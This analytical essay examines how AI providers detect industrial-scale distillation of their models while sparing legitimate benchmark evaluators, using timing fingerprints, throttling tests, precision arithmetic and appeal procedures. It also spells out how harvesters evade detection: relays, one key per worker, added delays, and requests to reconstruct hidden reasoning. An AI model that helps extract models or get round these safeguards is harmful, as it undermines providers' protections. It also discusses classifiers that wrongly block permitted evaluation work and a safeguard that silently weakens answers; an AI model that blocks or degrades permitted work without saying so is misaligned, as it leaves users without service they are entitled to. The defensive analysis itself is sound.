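The US agencies' advisory on Chinese distillation came out on 8 September 2026 as AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In it, NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviours, and to monitor three patterns of use in particular:

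- the ratio of subscriptions to usage
- new accounts that immediately use the maximum they can
- throughput on the scale of a large business.

The first indicator makes sense because, according to the agencies, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription that five people use around the clock will show far more activity than one person could produce. The indicator should rarely flag an evaluator who pays for each request through the API, although it could flag one who runs a benchmark through a subscription.

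The other two indicators also fit a large benchmark run from a new account fairly well. They separate business-scale use from personal use, so a provider that relies on them will need another way to clear evaluators of suspected distillation.

The agencies also say that campaigns avoid detection by spreading requests over the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and aggregators that hide customers' metadata, using software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They therefore recommend that providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare records. This could expose a campaign spread too thinly for any one company to notice, but it would also turn up evaluators, who send the same questions to several companies' models to compare them.

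### Eight workers and forty keys

A harvester can pay for each account with a different card and connect through a different address. But if one program controls all the accounts, a provider may still be able to link them by the timing of their requests. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied what a provider can learn from when each request arrived and when the model finished its answer.

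Suppose eight workers (copies of the same program) share 40 API keys, each from a different account. They take keys in order from a single list and start over after the fortieth. Each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request, so at most eight keys are busy at once. The busy keys tend to be neighbours on the list, and the busy stretch moves steadily along it. Forty unrelated customers would start and stop independently, so the number of busy accounts would vary much more.

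Khilar measures this with a ratio:

```
R = variance of the total number of requests in progress
    / sum of the variances for the individual keys
```

R is 1 for independent accounts and lower for accounts that take turns. For simplicity, this example assumes that the eight workers pick keys at random and that each is busy 80% of the time. The variance of the total is then 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Each worker is using any particular key 2% of the time, so the variance for one key is 8 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.157, or 6.27 for all 40. R is therefore 1.28 / 6.27, or about 0.2, which means the variance of the total is about a fifth of what it would be if 40 independent customers were using those keys.

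The provider can also estimate the number of workers. If the group starts two requests per second and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and start again, the group has about eight workers. In Khilar's tests, this estimate was usually within half a worker of the true number when workers were always busy.

When workers take keys from a shared list, each key overlaps most with its neighbours in the list. Khilar could recover the exact order of all 40 keys in the customer's list from that pattern. Other ways of choosing keys leave different traces. For example, if each worker goes through the list separately, a request on one key regularly follows the end of an answer on the key before it.

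### Finding the rest of a group

The provider mainly uses the method to extend a short list of accounts that other evidence has identified, which Khilar calls the seed. It ranks every other account by how well its timing fits the seed's. Three scores measure different kinds of fit, which are being busy when the seed is idle, starting a request just after one of the seed's answers ends, and being busy at the same moments as the seed. To choose among the scores, the program hides each seed account in turn and checks which score is best at finding it again.

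Khilar reports the quality of the ranking as an AUC (the same measure as AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 20% of a group's accounts as the seed and 20 minutes of traffic, the AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for four of the groups in a live test with 742 keys. Other groups were harder:

| How the software chooses a key | AUC from a 20% seed |
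|---|---|
| At random, legitimate company | 1.00 |
| Two keys per request, keeping the faster answer | 0.98 |
| At random, campaign | 0.92–0.95 |
| From a code computed from the task's ID | 0.94 |
| Same key until the provider refuses a request | 0.79–0.81 |
| Same key for 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |
| Next key on a shared list | 0.72 |
| One key for each agent task (earlier test) | 0.5 |

The group of eight workers with a shared list is among the harder ones to extend because each key's timing is related mainly to its neighbours' timing. A seed that contains keys 3 and 20 provides little information about key 31.

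A ranking with a high AUC can still contain many false matches. In an earlier test with 703 keys, the campaign that chose keys at random had an AUC of 0.97, so on average about 20 unrelated keys, or 3%, ranked above a campaign key. When Khilar took as many top-ranked keys as the campaign had, only 72% of them belonged to it. At the same AUC, in a service with 100,000 unrelated accounts, an average of 3,000 would rank above a campaign account.

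The strongest results held up on real traffic. Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models, has released records of its requests, and Khilar added artificial campaigns to three one-hour samples with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts each. The same four groups reached AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00. Khilar had frozen the code before opening two of the three samples. Searching without a seed worked much worse and did not find the artificial shared-list campaign in any sample.

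A harvester can avoid all of this by giving each worker one key and never switching. Khilar proves that no timing test can distinguish the resulting traffic from that of independent customers who each run a script. In simulations, this approach kept 98% of the speed of switching between keys when rate limits were loose, but only 55–61% when limits were tight and there were few workers. Timing tests therefore work best against harvesters who use ordinary key-switching software and haven't tried to disguise their timing.

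### A legitimate company looks the same

Khilar used the company in the table to represent an innocent customer, with four workers spreading one queue of jobs over ten keys. In every test, the program that sorts groups by their timing gave the company the same label as the campaign that chose keys at random. Ranking also picked out the company's keys more accurately than the campaign's. When Khilar took the ten top-ranked keys, all of them belonged to the company.

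An evaluation team that spreads a benchmark over ten keys to finish sooner would be in the same position as the company. Khilar concludes that timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it, and recommends using timing to extend a list of accounts only after an alarm that is specifically about extraction. Even then, if a detector mistakenly flags two of the evaluators' accounts, timing may add the other eight. The longer list will look convincing because the accounts really are linked.

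Groups of accounts also fairly often share the software that sends their requests. In one of the Chutes samples, Khilar found 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. If the requests had been assigned to accounts at random, the counts would have had a standard deviation of about 14, so a program was almost certainly assigning them to each account in turn. Khilar found a similar group of 56 accounts in a different sample, but doesn't know who ran either group or whether the operators were doing anything wrong.

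One group of sixteen accounts looked more like evaluation. Each account sent exactly 273 requests to a different model, and all were active at the same times. Khilar thinks benchmark software produced this pattern by sending each prompt to many models at once. That seems most likely, though a harvester who collects answers from several models and keeps the best one would produce the same pattern. A provider that sells only its own models would see just a small part of the pattern.

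### Slowing accounts at random

Accounts can be busy at related times by coincidence, for example because their owners work the same hours. To rule this out, the provider can slow a suspected group of accounts at randomly chosen times and check whether other accounts become busier during those periods. If they do, the group's work has probably moved to them. Khilar proposed this randomised throttling test in the earlier study of prompts, and it should detect the automatic switching that the agencies describe.

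Suppose the provider divides a day into ten periods and randomly picks five in which to slow the group. There are 252 ways to pick five periods out of ten. The probability that the other accounts would by chance be busier in all five slowed periods than in any of the remaining five is therefore 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. This calculation doesn't depend on what ordinary traffic looks like, so it avoids thresholds that go out of date.

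The test detects when a backup account takes over from another account. Many innocent teams have backup accounts, because a long job would otherwise stop whenever one account reached its limit. An evaluator halfway through a 12,000-question set has as much reason to switch as a harvester does. When the provider slows such a team's main account, the team's software moves the work to a backup, and the test correctly links the two accounts. Lowering the false-alarm rate for coincidences would not prevent this result, since the connection is real.

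Khilar's later study measured this problem with a gentler experiment. For each request, the provider randomly decides, with even odds, whether to hold back the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. A worker waiting for a delayed answer sends its next request slightly later, and if that request uses another key, the delay shows up there. In two live tests, the effect was 13 to 18 standard deviations from chance for the campaigns that changed keys with every request and added no delays of their own. For the legitimate company, it was 13 and 14. None of the 50 groups of simulated ordinary users in either test showed an effect significant at the 1% level. The experiment is therefore very good at clearing unrelated customers of suspicion, but it doesn't help clear a legitimate team.

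Throttling also spoils any benchmark that measures response times, and it may make an agent run out of time on tasks it would otherwise have completed. The coin-flip version is designed to add only 75 milliseconds per answer on average, but two seconds of random delay in the customer's software was enough to hide the effect in a 36-minute test. Neither version detects a harvester who never switches accounts.

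### Traffic that moves to a new model

Timing over days might reveal more about purpose than timing over seconds. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone distilling a model has a reason to switch like this, since a better model should produce better training data.

Evaluators hurry to new models too, and often more completely. Somebody who tests each model on release sends all of that day's requests to the new one. Some applications also move overnight because their software always requests the latest version. A quick shift is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the traffic before and after it matters more:

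| Customer (illustrative) | Week before release | Release day | Following month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Almost nothing | 80,000 requests to the new model | Almost nothing until the next release |
| Harvester | 100,000 a day to the old model | 50,000 to each model | 100,000 a day, mostly to the new model |
| Business application | 100,000 a day to the old model | A few hundred trial requests | A gradual move to the new model |
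| Relay | Many customers' requests to several models | Some customers switch | A lasting mix |

An evaluator's burst of traffic ends when the questions run out, while a harvester redirects its existing steady traffic to the new model and continues because there are always more answers to collect. By this measure, MiniMax's alleged behaviour fits harvesting much better than a single release-day benchmark, though it could also fit a relay whose customers wanted the new model. Anthropic doesn't say how long the shift lasted, or how much of its other customers' traffic moved in the same 24 hours, which an outsider would need for comparison.

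There are exceptions both ways, since a small training set can be collected in an afternoon and some evaluators rerun their tests for months. Checking whether later requests contain new questions would help, but the provider would have to wait for those requests. At the average rate Anthropic gives for DeepSeek's July traffic, a week's wait would let another 6 million exchanges through.

The match between the timing of MiniMax's traffic and its product roadmap is weaker evidence. Heavy traffic before a launch is consistent with collecting training data, but labs also test rivals' models at that stage. The volume of MiniMax's traffic, rather than its timing, makes testing an implausible explanation.

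### When the accounts belong to a relay

Account links are most misleading when they lead to a relay. The agencies call the unofficial relays in China "transfer stations". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes sellers who advertise them on marketplaces such as Taobao and let customers buy credits anonymously. Many of these relays run on a few free programs, such as new-api and one-api, which rotate the real account credentials, handle billing and standardize prompts. According to Unit 42, many of the users are developers looking for cheap access.

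The two groups of Chutes accounts received requests in turn, which Khilar says matches a standard setting in new-api. Khilar also cites a campaign that relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 56 requests per account, so hardly any would have stood out by volume.

A provider that links those 5,380 accounts through payments or timing has correctly identified the relay, but not who wrote the requests. A researcher who runs a benchmark through a reseller uses the same accounts, cards and software as the reseller's other customers, including any harvester. Even shared wording that a provider might take for a harvester's template could come from the relay's software.

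Researchers may use a reseller because it is cheaper or because the provider doesn't sell in their country. They may then unintentionally supply training data, since the reseller relays every answer and could keep or sell copies.

Linking the accounts can help an honest evaluator. If a relay sends a 500-question test through 46 accounts in turn, each account receives about 11 questions, too few for the provider to recognise the test. Once the provider links the accounts, it can see all 500 questions arriving in the order of the published file and then stopping. It can also see whether another customer of the same relay is sending new questions every day. Acting on the difference is harder, because both customers share the 46 accounts, and blocking them would stop both customers.

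## From an alarm to a decision

A provider with an alarm and a list of linked accounts still has to decide what to do about them. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are harvesting, is a better guide to that decision than the false-positive rate, which doesn't show how many of the flagged accounts are innocent. Precision can be low even when the false-positive rate is tiny.

### How a rate below 0.1% can produce mostly false alarms

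Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one detector (all figures illustrative):

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesters | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Evaluators | 5,000 | 15% | 750 |
| Everyone else | 994,500 | 0.01% | 99 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 1,299 |

The detector flags 849 of the 999,500 innocent accounts, a false-positive rate of about 0.085%. Yet only 450 of the 1,299 flagged accounts are harvesting, so precision is about 35%. Suspending every flagged account would cut off nearly two innocent customers for each harvester.

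Evaluators are 0.5% of the accounts but account for 88% of the false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate for everyone else tenfold would raise precision only from 35% to 37%, while cutting the rate for evaluators from 15% to 1% would raise it to 75%. The overall false-positive rate doesn't reveal this, because evaluators are too few to affect it much.

Precision also depends on how common harvesting is. With 5,000 harvesters instead of 500, the same detector would have 84% precision, and with 50 it would have 5%. A provider that drives most harvesters away should therefore expect its remaining alarms to become less reliable, even if the detector stays the same.

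Research papers often report scores that leave this out. Liu and colleagues compare detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of innocent windows the detector doesn't flag. Their MMD test scores 95.1% and the Mahalanobis test 87.4%, but a modest gap in this score can mean a large difference in how often alarms are right. Suppose one traffic window in 1,000 contains harvesting, and harvesting makes up a tenth of the traffic in that window. At the rates they measured, about 24% of the MMD test's alarms would be right, compared with 0.6% of the Mahalanobis test's.

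A published precision figure can also mislead. Khilar found that when the two-scale test detected a planted campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. That figure covers only weeks when a campaign was present. In a week when a GSM8K benchmark triggers the alarm, none of the flagged accounts are harvesting.

### Adding a second signal

Bayes' rule gives the effect of further evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the number of guilty accounts for each innocent one:

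```
odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(signal | harvesting) / P(signal | innocent)
```

Among the flagged accounts, the odds of harvesting are 450 to 849, or 0.53. If an account also shows an independent signal that is 20 times more likely under harvesting, the odds rise to 10.6, which is a probability of about 91% (10.6 / 11.6).

The provider has to measure the likelihood ratio among accounts that it has already flagged. Suppose 60% of harvesters send every request in a single template, compared with 3% of innocent accounts overall, a ratio of 20. Most innocent accounts in the flagged group are evaluators, though, and half of those may use a template because their test software adds one. Selecting the flagged accounts that use a template would then leave 270 harvesters and about 378 innocent accounts, so precision would rise only to 42%, instead of the 91%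 that a ratio of 20 implies.

The same problem arises when an investigator multiplies the factors for volume and repetition together. Someone who sends 500 questions five times produces many requests and many repeats, both because of one decision about how to run the test. Suppose each signal alone multiplies the odds by 20. One signal would raise the 35% to 91%, and multiplying both would raise it to 99.5%. If the two always occur together, the second adds no information and 91% is correct. The investigator would expect about one flagged account in 200 to be innocent, when the real figure is about one in 12.

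A provider with enough resolved cases can count how many flagged accounts with *both* signals turned out to be harvesting, instead of multiplying. With few cases, it can look for one innocent explanation that covers everything it has seen. Shared payment cards and matching timing don't raise the odds of harvesting much, because an evaluation team's accounts have those too.

### What Anthropic's October figures cover

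Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. According to Khilar, the post also reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, many within two hours of starting to harvest, and that the classifiers' false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

The detector in the table above would also meet that standard, despite flagging 15% of evaluators. The published figure doesn't show whether Anthropic's detector does the same. Khilar cites the rate as a reason to trust an alarm's list of accounts as a starting point for finding others, but that doesn't follow unless we know how common harvesting is.

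It is also unclear from Khilar's summary what the rate is a share of. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attaches it to a two-stage classifier that blocks requests for Claude's hidden reasoning. Limits and bans on accounts are a separate matter in that report. The difference is large (the base figures here are again illustrative):

| 0.1% of what? | Base | Errors at that rate |
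|---|---|---|
| Innocent requests | 1 billion | 1 million wrongly blocked requests |
| Innocent accounts | 10 million | 10,000 wrongly banned accounts |
| Banned accounts | 30,000 | 30 wrongly banned accounts |

The last row isn't strictly a false-positive rate, but companies sometimes use the term loosely. 许's reading, which fits the first row, seems most likely. If it is right, the figure applies to blocked requests and gives no error rate for bans.

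Even a low error rate per request can matter a great deal to an evaluator. If 0.1% of requests were wrongly blocked at random, a 2,500-request maths run would lose two or three answers. An agent benchmark would suffer more, because one blocked call can ruin a whole attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 77.5 calls per task on SWE-bench Pro, so about 7% of attempts, or 54 of the 730 tasks, would hit at least one block.

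However, errors are probably concentrated among customers whose requests resemble what the classifier looks for. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a June estimate from Anthropic for a different safeguard, aimed at the use of Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those figures are shares of affected traffic and customers, not error rates, but an effect that is tiny on average can similarly be large for a few customers. If the affected organisations sent 0.3% of all traffic, a tenth of their requests would be affected.

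The October classifier may pose little risk to most evaluators, because scoring a test rarely requires hidden reasoning. It poses more risk to security testers, and possibly to some ordinary evaluators, because the blocked techniques that 许 lists include asking Claude to write its reasoning inside particular tags. Many test templates ask a model to put its working in one marked section and its answer in another, so that software can find the answer. A good classifier would distinguish that from an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. A separate error rate for evaluators would show whether this one does, but neither 许 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports one.

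Both reports say Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests, but neither gives a count or names an affected customer. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged customers for certain blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. A safeguard could meet that condition on average and still wrongly block hundreds of requests from one research group, which would then have to pay for them. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, trillions of tokens' worth, by turning distillers away, so the charges are unlikely to be meant to make money from mistakes.

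The 90 to 99% reduction rests on Anthropic's own estimates of how much reasoning distillers extracted, according to Radar Digital, which adds that Anthropic has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the new defences. If the number of harvesting accounts fell by as much as the data did, any unchanged alarm would have become less precise.

The speed of the bans limits the evidence that can support them. Many of the best signs for telling evaluation from harvesting, such as whether new questions keep coming after a test should have ended, take days or weeks to appear. A ban within two hours must be based on the content of the requests or on links to accounts the provider already knows about. Banning an account that quickly is reasonable when it repeatedly tries to extract hidden reasoning, but much less so when it sends 2,000 maths problems.

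### Steps from a flag to an appeal

Radar Digital describes Anthropic's response as graduated, with blocked requests first, stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and then possible bans. A fuller procedure for suspected harvesting could have six steps:

| Step | Evidence it needs | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | One detector above its threshold | A reviewer's time |
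| Human review | The flag, plus enough traffic to examine | Staff read an innocent customer's prompts |
| Question to the customer | No innocent explanation that the traffic confirms | Delay for an honest customer, or a warning to a harvester |
| Temporary limit | A substantial chance of harvesting, with requests still arriving | A slower benchmark run, perhaps a missed deadline |
| Suspension | Signals that no single innocent explanation covers, checked by a second reviewer | Lost service, abandoned research and possibly a damaged reputation |
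| Appeal | A checkable fact that undermines the reason for suspension | An innocent customer stays out, or a harvester gets back in |

How sure the provider should be before it acts depends on what each mistake costs. Let C be the cost of a measure when the customer is innocent and B its benefit when the customer is harvesting. The measure is worth taking when the probability of harvesting is above

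```
C / (C + B)
```

If temporarily limiting an innocent customer does half as much harm as limiting a harvester prevents, the threshold is 33%, and the first alarm, at 35%, would just justify the limit. If a wrongful suspension does 20 times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the threshold is about 95%, and even an account at 91% should keep its access for now. These estimates of harm are guesses, and a provider has a reason to underestimate C, because the customer bears most of it.

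Flagging an account automatically takes little effort, but reviewing it is slow. At half an hour each, the 1,299 flagged accounts would take one person about 16 weeks. Reviewing linked accounts together saves time. Even so, Khilar calculates that if innocent groups with shared software outnumber campaigns ten to one, an alarm based on timing alone will send reviewers 11 groups for every real campaign.

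A question to the customer works best when the provider can check the answer against later traffic. The provider can ask which test the customer is running, how many questions it has, and how many times they will run it. The answers give an expected number of requests and a stopping point. A customer who is distilling the model can lie, but must then either stop where the invented test would end or contradict their answer. Asking directly whether they are distilling the model is useless, since everyone will say no.

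The temporary limit should be visible to the customer and should not change the model's answers. According to the description Willison quotes, Anthropic's safeguard against developing competing models would reduce Claude's effectiveness without telling the user. Its measures against distillation attempts, by contrast, are visible. An evaluator who hits a visible limit can wait or report an incomplete run instead of unknowingly testing a weakened model and publishing a wrong score.

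A provider can also block particular requests before it is sure about the account. A harvester who loses access to hidden reasoning can still collect ordinary answers, but they are less useful for training. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic also restricts some features for everyone. For example, API accounts created after 31 August can't edit Claude's earlier context in compatible models. Restrictions like this don't require the provider to accuse anyone, though some developers had to update their software.

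Suspension hurts honest customers, such as a researcher with only one account, more than large harvesting networks. In the reseller networks that Anthropic described in February, a new account replaces each one the company bans. Suspending a campaign's accounts one at a time therefore achieves little, and it is usually better to wait until the evidence covers the whole group.

Anthropic also shares technical indicators of distillation with other labs, cloud platforms and authorities, so a mistake could affect a customer's dealings with other providers. A provider should therefore be able to withdraw an indicator after a successful appeal. Preferably, it should wait for the appeal before sharing an indicator that identifies a customer.

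An appeal is useful only if someone other than the original reviewer decides it and the customer knows the reason for the suspension. A reason such as "You sent 40,000 different questions after telling us your test had 5,000" is specific enough to answer and reveals little about the detector. If the only reason given is "Your account violated our policies," an innocent customer has to guess what to explain.

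### A university group runs a maths test five times

A university group wants to know how reliably a new model solves maths problems. Three researchers open educational accounts, pay with the same university card, and start sending the 500 questions in MATH-500. They plan to run the test five times. After 1,500 requests, a detector flags the three accounts because they are all new and all sending maths questions.

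At this point the probability of harvesting is about 35%, the same as for any flagged account. The reviewer removes the group's standard instructions from the prompts and finds exactly 500 different questions, each sent three times. The questions match the published test and arrive in the same order as in its file. The group hasn't concentrated its retries on the questions the model got wrong.

Suppose that complete, even coverage of a known test is 30 times as common among flagged evaluators and other innocent accounts as among flagged harvesters. The odds of harvesting then fall from 0.53 to about 0.018, a probability of under 2%. The shared card and the new educational accounts don't raise that probability, because they fit a research group just as well. The accounts' age also helped set off the alarm, so it shouldn't be counted again.

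The reviewer takes no action and checks again the next day. The traffic has stopped at 2,500 requests, the number expected from five runs of the test, so the reviewer closes the case without questioning the group.

If an automatic limit had interrupted the fourth run at question 300, the provider should lift the limit and tell the group which requests failed. The researchers could then send the remaining questions, or repeat the run if the model had changed in the meantime, losing perhaps a day.

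The provider should also record that it cleared the group's benchmark, so that the same questions don't start another investigation when the group returns to test another model. The exemption should cover only that benchmark. Otherwise someone could run a benchmark, wait for clearance, and then use the same accounts to collect outputs for distillation.

The group could still have trained on all 2,500 answers, and s1 got good results from only 1,000 examples. The provider accepts this small risk of a fairly small loss because investigating every group that finishes a public test would cost far more.

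### A pool of new accounts sends fresh problems for weeks

In the second case, a detector raises a similar alarm about six new accounts that send maths and coding problems. Each account sends a modest 125 requests a day, and all six have been active for three weeks.

The reviewer finds no match with any public test and almost no repeated questions. That could be harvesting or a large private benchmark. Payment records link the six accounts to another six, and timing adds 28 candidates. Because timing can also pick out unrelated accounts, the reviewer reads prompts from each candidate before adding it to the case. Eight turn out to be ordinary customers with unrelated requests. The remaining 32 accounts have sent about 84,000 requests in 21 days, or about 4,000 a day.

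The links show that one operator probably runs all 32 accounts, but not why, so the probability of harvesting stays near 35%. The provider caps the group at its current rate and asks what it is testing. The operator replies that it has a private benchmark of 100,000 questions and is sending each one once. A benchmark that large is unusual but possible, and the explanation fits the traffic so far. At 4,000 questions a day, the test should end on day 25.

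On day 26, new questions are still arriving. The provider lowers the cap to 1,000 requests a day for the whole group and asks again. The operator doesn't reply, and over the next week the accounts use the full allowance on problems they haven't sent before. The reviewer also notices that many prompts now include a finished answer and an instruction to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

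Suppose that a harvester is ten times as likely as an innocent flagged customer to continue with new questions after the declared end. Seeing this raises the odds from 0.53 to 5.3, a probability of 84%. Requests for reconstructed reasoning, if treated as independent evidence, might multiply the odds by another 20 and take the probability to 99%. But a company that writes maths workbooks could show both signals, since it needs a steady supply of new problems and already has the answers. The reviewer therefore multiplies the odds by only 4 for the second signal, which gives a probability of about 95.5%, just above the example threshold for suspension.

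A second reviewer looks for other evidence for the workbook explanation and finds none. The provider suspends all 32 accounts together on day 32. In its notice, it gives two reasons: the operator used many accounts under different names, and the traffic did not match the operator's description of the test. The first reason may be enough to justify suspension under the provider's terms, whatever the operator wanted the answers for. If the provider later publishes the case, it should keep that breach separate from its conclusion about distillation.

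The operator appeals and now says it is a tutoring company. The provider asks for an explanation of the 32 names and for published exercises that match some of the prompts. If the operator can supply both, the provider should let it back in with one properly identified account. The operator supplies neither, so the suspension stands.

From the first review to the suspension, the group collected another 23,000 exchanges. A ban on day 21 would have prevented that, but the provider would have had to ban on a probability of 35%. The lower cap prevented about 21,000 exchanges in the last week without requiring the provider to be sure. The larger failure came in the three weeks before the first alarm, when the operator collected 84,000 exchanges.

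### How to measure the error rate on evaluators

A provider that plants genuine benchmark runs in ordinary traffic and counts the alarms is testing only the detector. It should also send those runs through the rest of the procedure, without telling the human reviewers which cases are tests, and count how many evaluators it limits and suspends as well as how many requests are lost. If one team loses all of its 2,500 requests and 999 similar teams lose none, the error rate is 0.1% by either measure, but the evaluator count also shows that one team lost its entire run.

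Results should also be reported separately for each kind of evaluation, at least for single-subject tests, broad suites, agent benchmarks, model judges and security tests. A detector that looks for concentrated maths traffic may never flag a general-knowledge test, and averaging its results on maths and general-knowledge tests would again hide the problem.

A provider needs a large sample to show that its false-alarm rate is low. If it tests n independent evaluators and flags none, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 evaluators, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Running one team's benchmark 300 times doesn't count as 300 evaluators. Khilar makes a similar point about traffic. One detector raised no false alarms in 960 windows, which seems to limit the rate to 0.3%, but the windows came from only 24 weeks, and those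 in the same week resembled each other. Counting by weeks gives a limit of about 12%.

Appeals are a poor substitute for such a test, because many innocent customers won't appeal. If the provider suspended all 1,299 accounts in the first example and a tenth of the innocent ones appealed successfully, it would reverse about 85 suspensions. The error rate would appear to be 6.5%, even though 65% of the suspensions were wrong.

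The provider can get a better estimate of precision by leaving a small random sample of flagged accounts active under a cap and watching them for several weeks. Most evaluators are likely to stop or repeat their tests, while harvesters are likely to keep sending new material. A 5% sample of the 1,299 accounts would contain 65, enough to estimate precision to within about 12 percentage points. Some harvesting would continue in the meantime, and a few accounts would remain hard to classify.

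Known evaluators are a seriously unrepresentative test group. The organisations a provider can easily name tend to have old accounts, regular habits and a contact at the company. The group is much less likely to include a student with a new account and an unpublished test, who is much more likely to set off an alarm.

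## Letting evaluators declare themselves

A provider has to infer an evaluator's purpose mainly because nobody has told it. An evaluator could submit a plan before starting a benchmark run, and the provider could then check the traffic against it. This can't show what anyone later does with the answers, but it can limit how many answers someone who lies about their purpose collects, and it can spare honest evaluators many false alarms.

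### What a declaration could contain

Suppose a research group wants to run a 500-question maths test five times on a new model. The group proves its identity, names the test, gives the number of requests and the last day of testing, and promises not to train on the answers. The provider issues an API key for this evaluation alone. Five runs take 2,500 requests, and the provider might add 10% for failed calls. The key stops working after 2,750 requests or at the end of the last day, whichever comes first.

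| Element | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Who is answerable for the key | What they will do with the answers |
| Separate key | Which requests belong to the run | What the group sends from other accounts |
| Stated test set | Whether the group sends the questions it declared | Whether it chose them for testing or for training |
| Request budget | The most the group can collect with this key | Whether that is enough to train on |
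| End date | When the traffic should stop | Whether another declaration will follow |
| Promise not to train | That later training would break an agreement | Whether the group keeps its word |

The budget and the end date are the most useful elements, because the provider can enforce both without trusting anyone. The identity and the promise matter if evidence of training later turns up, because the provider then knows whom to hold responsible.

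The provider can easily check the questions when the test is public. For a private test, the group can send the provider a hash of each question, which is a short code computed from its text. The same text always gives the same code, but working back from the code to a long, unknown question is impractical. As requests arrive, the provider computes the code for each question and compares it with the list. It can then confirm that the group is sending the 500 questions it declared, without having seen any of them in advance.

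Agent benchmarks need a budget based mainly on attempts, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps a new model will take. A group that plans three passes over the 730 tasks of SWE-bench Pro could declare 2,190 attempts and agree on only a generous upper limit for calls.

The provider should excuse only the behaviour that a declaration explains. In the maths example, that is the volume, the repeated questions and the single topic. The group doesn't need hidden reasoning or the reasoning behind a finished answer, so the provider should treat requests for those as it would from anyone else. A security tester who needs to send such requests would have to declare them.

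### Programmes that already exist

Anthropic already arranges access for some evaluators. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its release on 9 June 2026, so Anthropic knew who was sending the traffic and why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes outside testers who receive different versions, including some without the training to refuse harmful requests. These testers included METR, a research group that studies risks from advanced AI, and the UK AI Security Institute.

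Anthropic's trusted access programmes are closer to declared access, because each lifts a particular restriction for known people with a stated purpose. According to its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic gave vetted cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic described no equivalent in the post for evaluators whom its distillation classifier flags.

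An evaluator embedded in the provider's own organisation hardly needs a declaration, because the provider can label that traffic itself.

These arrangements depend on the provider choosing the evaluator, and an evaluator who hopes for early access to the next model has a reason not to annoy the provider. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, addresses this in its published testing policy. It accepts and discloses donations from AI labs, but it publishes scores for new models within 30 days of release, and no sponsor can delay them. Invitations also don't help a student with a new account and an unpublished test. To help that student, providers would have to accept applications for declared access from people they don't know.

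### Rival labs and the 2025 dispute

A rival lab is the most awkward applicant because its evaluations usually help it build something. Anthropic wrote in the system card that "Using Claude to develop competing models already violates our Terms of Service." Lambert said on Latent Space's podcast that the large labs' terms have for years banned training competing models on their outputs. He saw these terms less as a contract than as a condition of service, which lets a provider cut off a customer who breaks it. He recalled OpenAI doing this to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

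A ban on development covers more than a ban on training. A lab might test Claude, learn that its own model is worse at coding, and spend a month fixing that. The lab would then have used Claude to develop a competing model without training on Claude's answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI had a dispute over roughly this distinction in August 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 1 August that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to WIRED's report, partly reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and safety prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI used the results to adjust its own models where needed.

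Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service". Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She called Anthropic's decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Nulty said Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", which he also described as standard practice.

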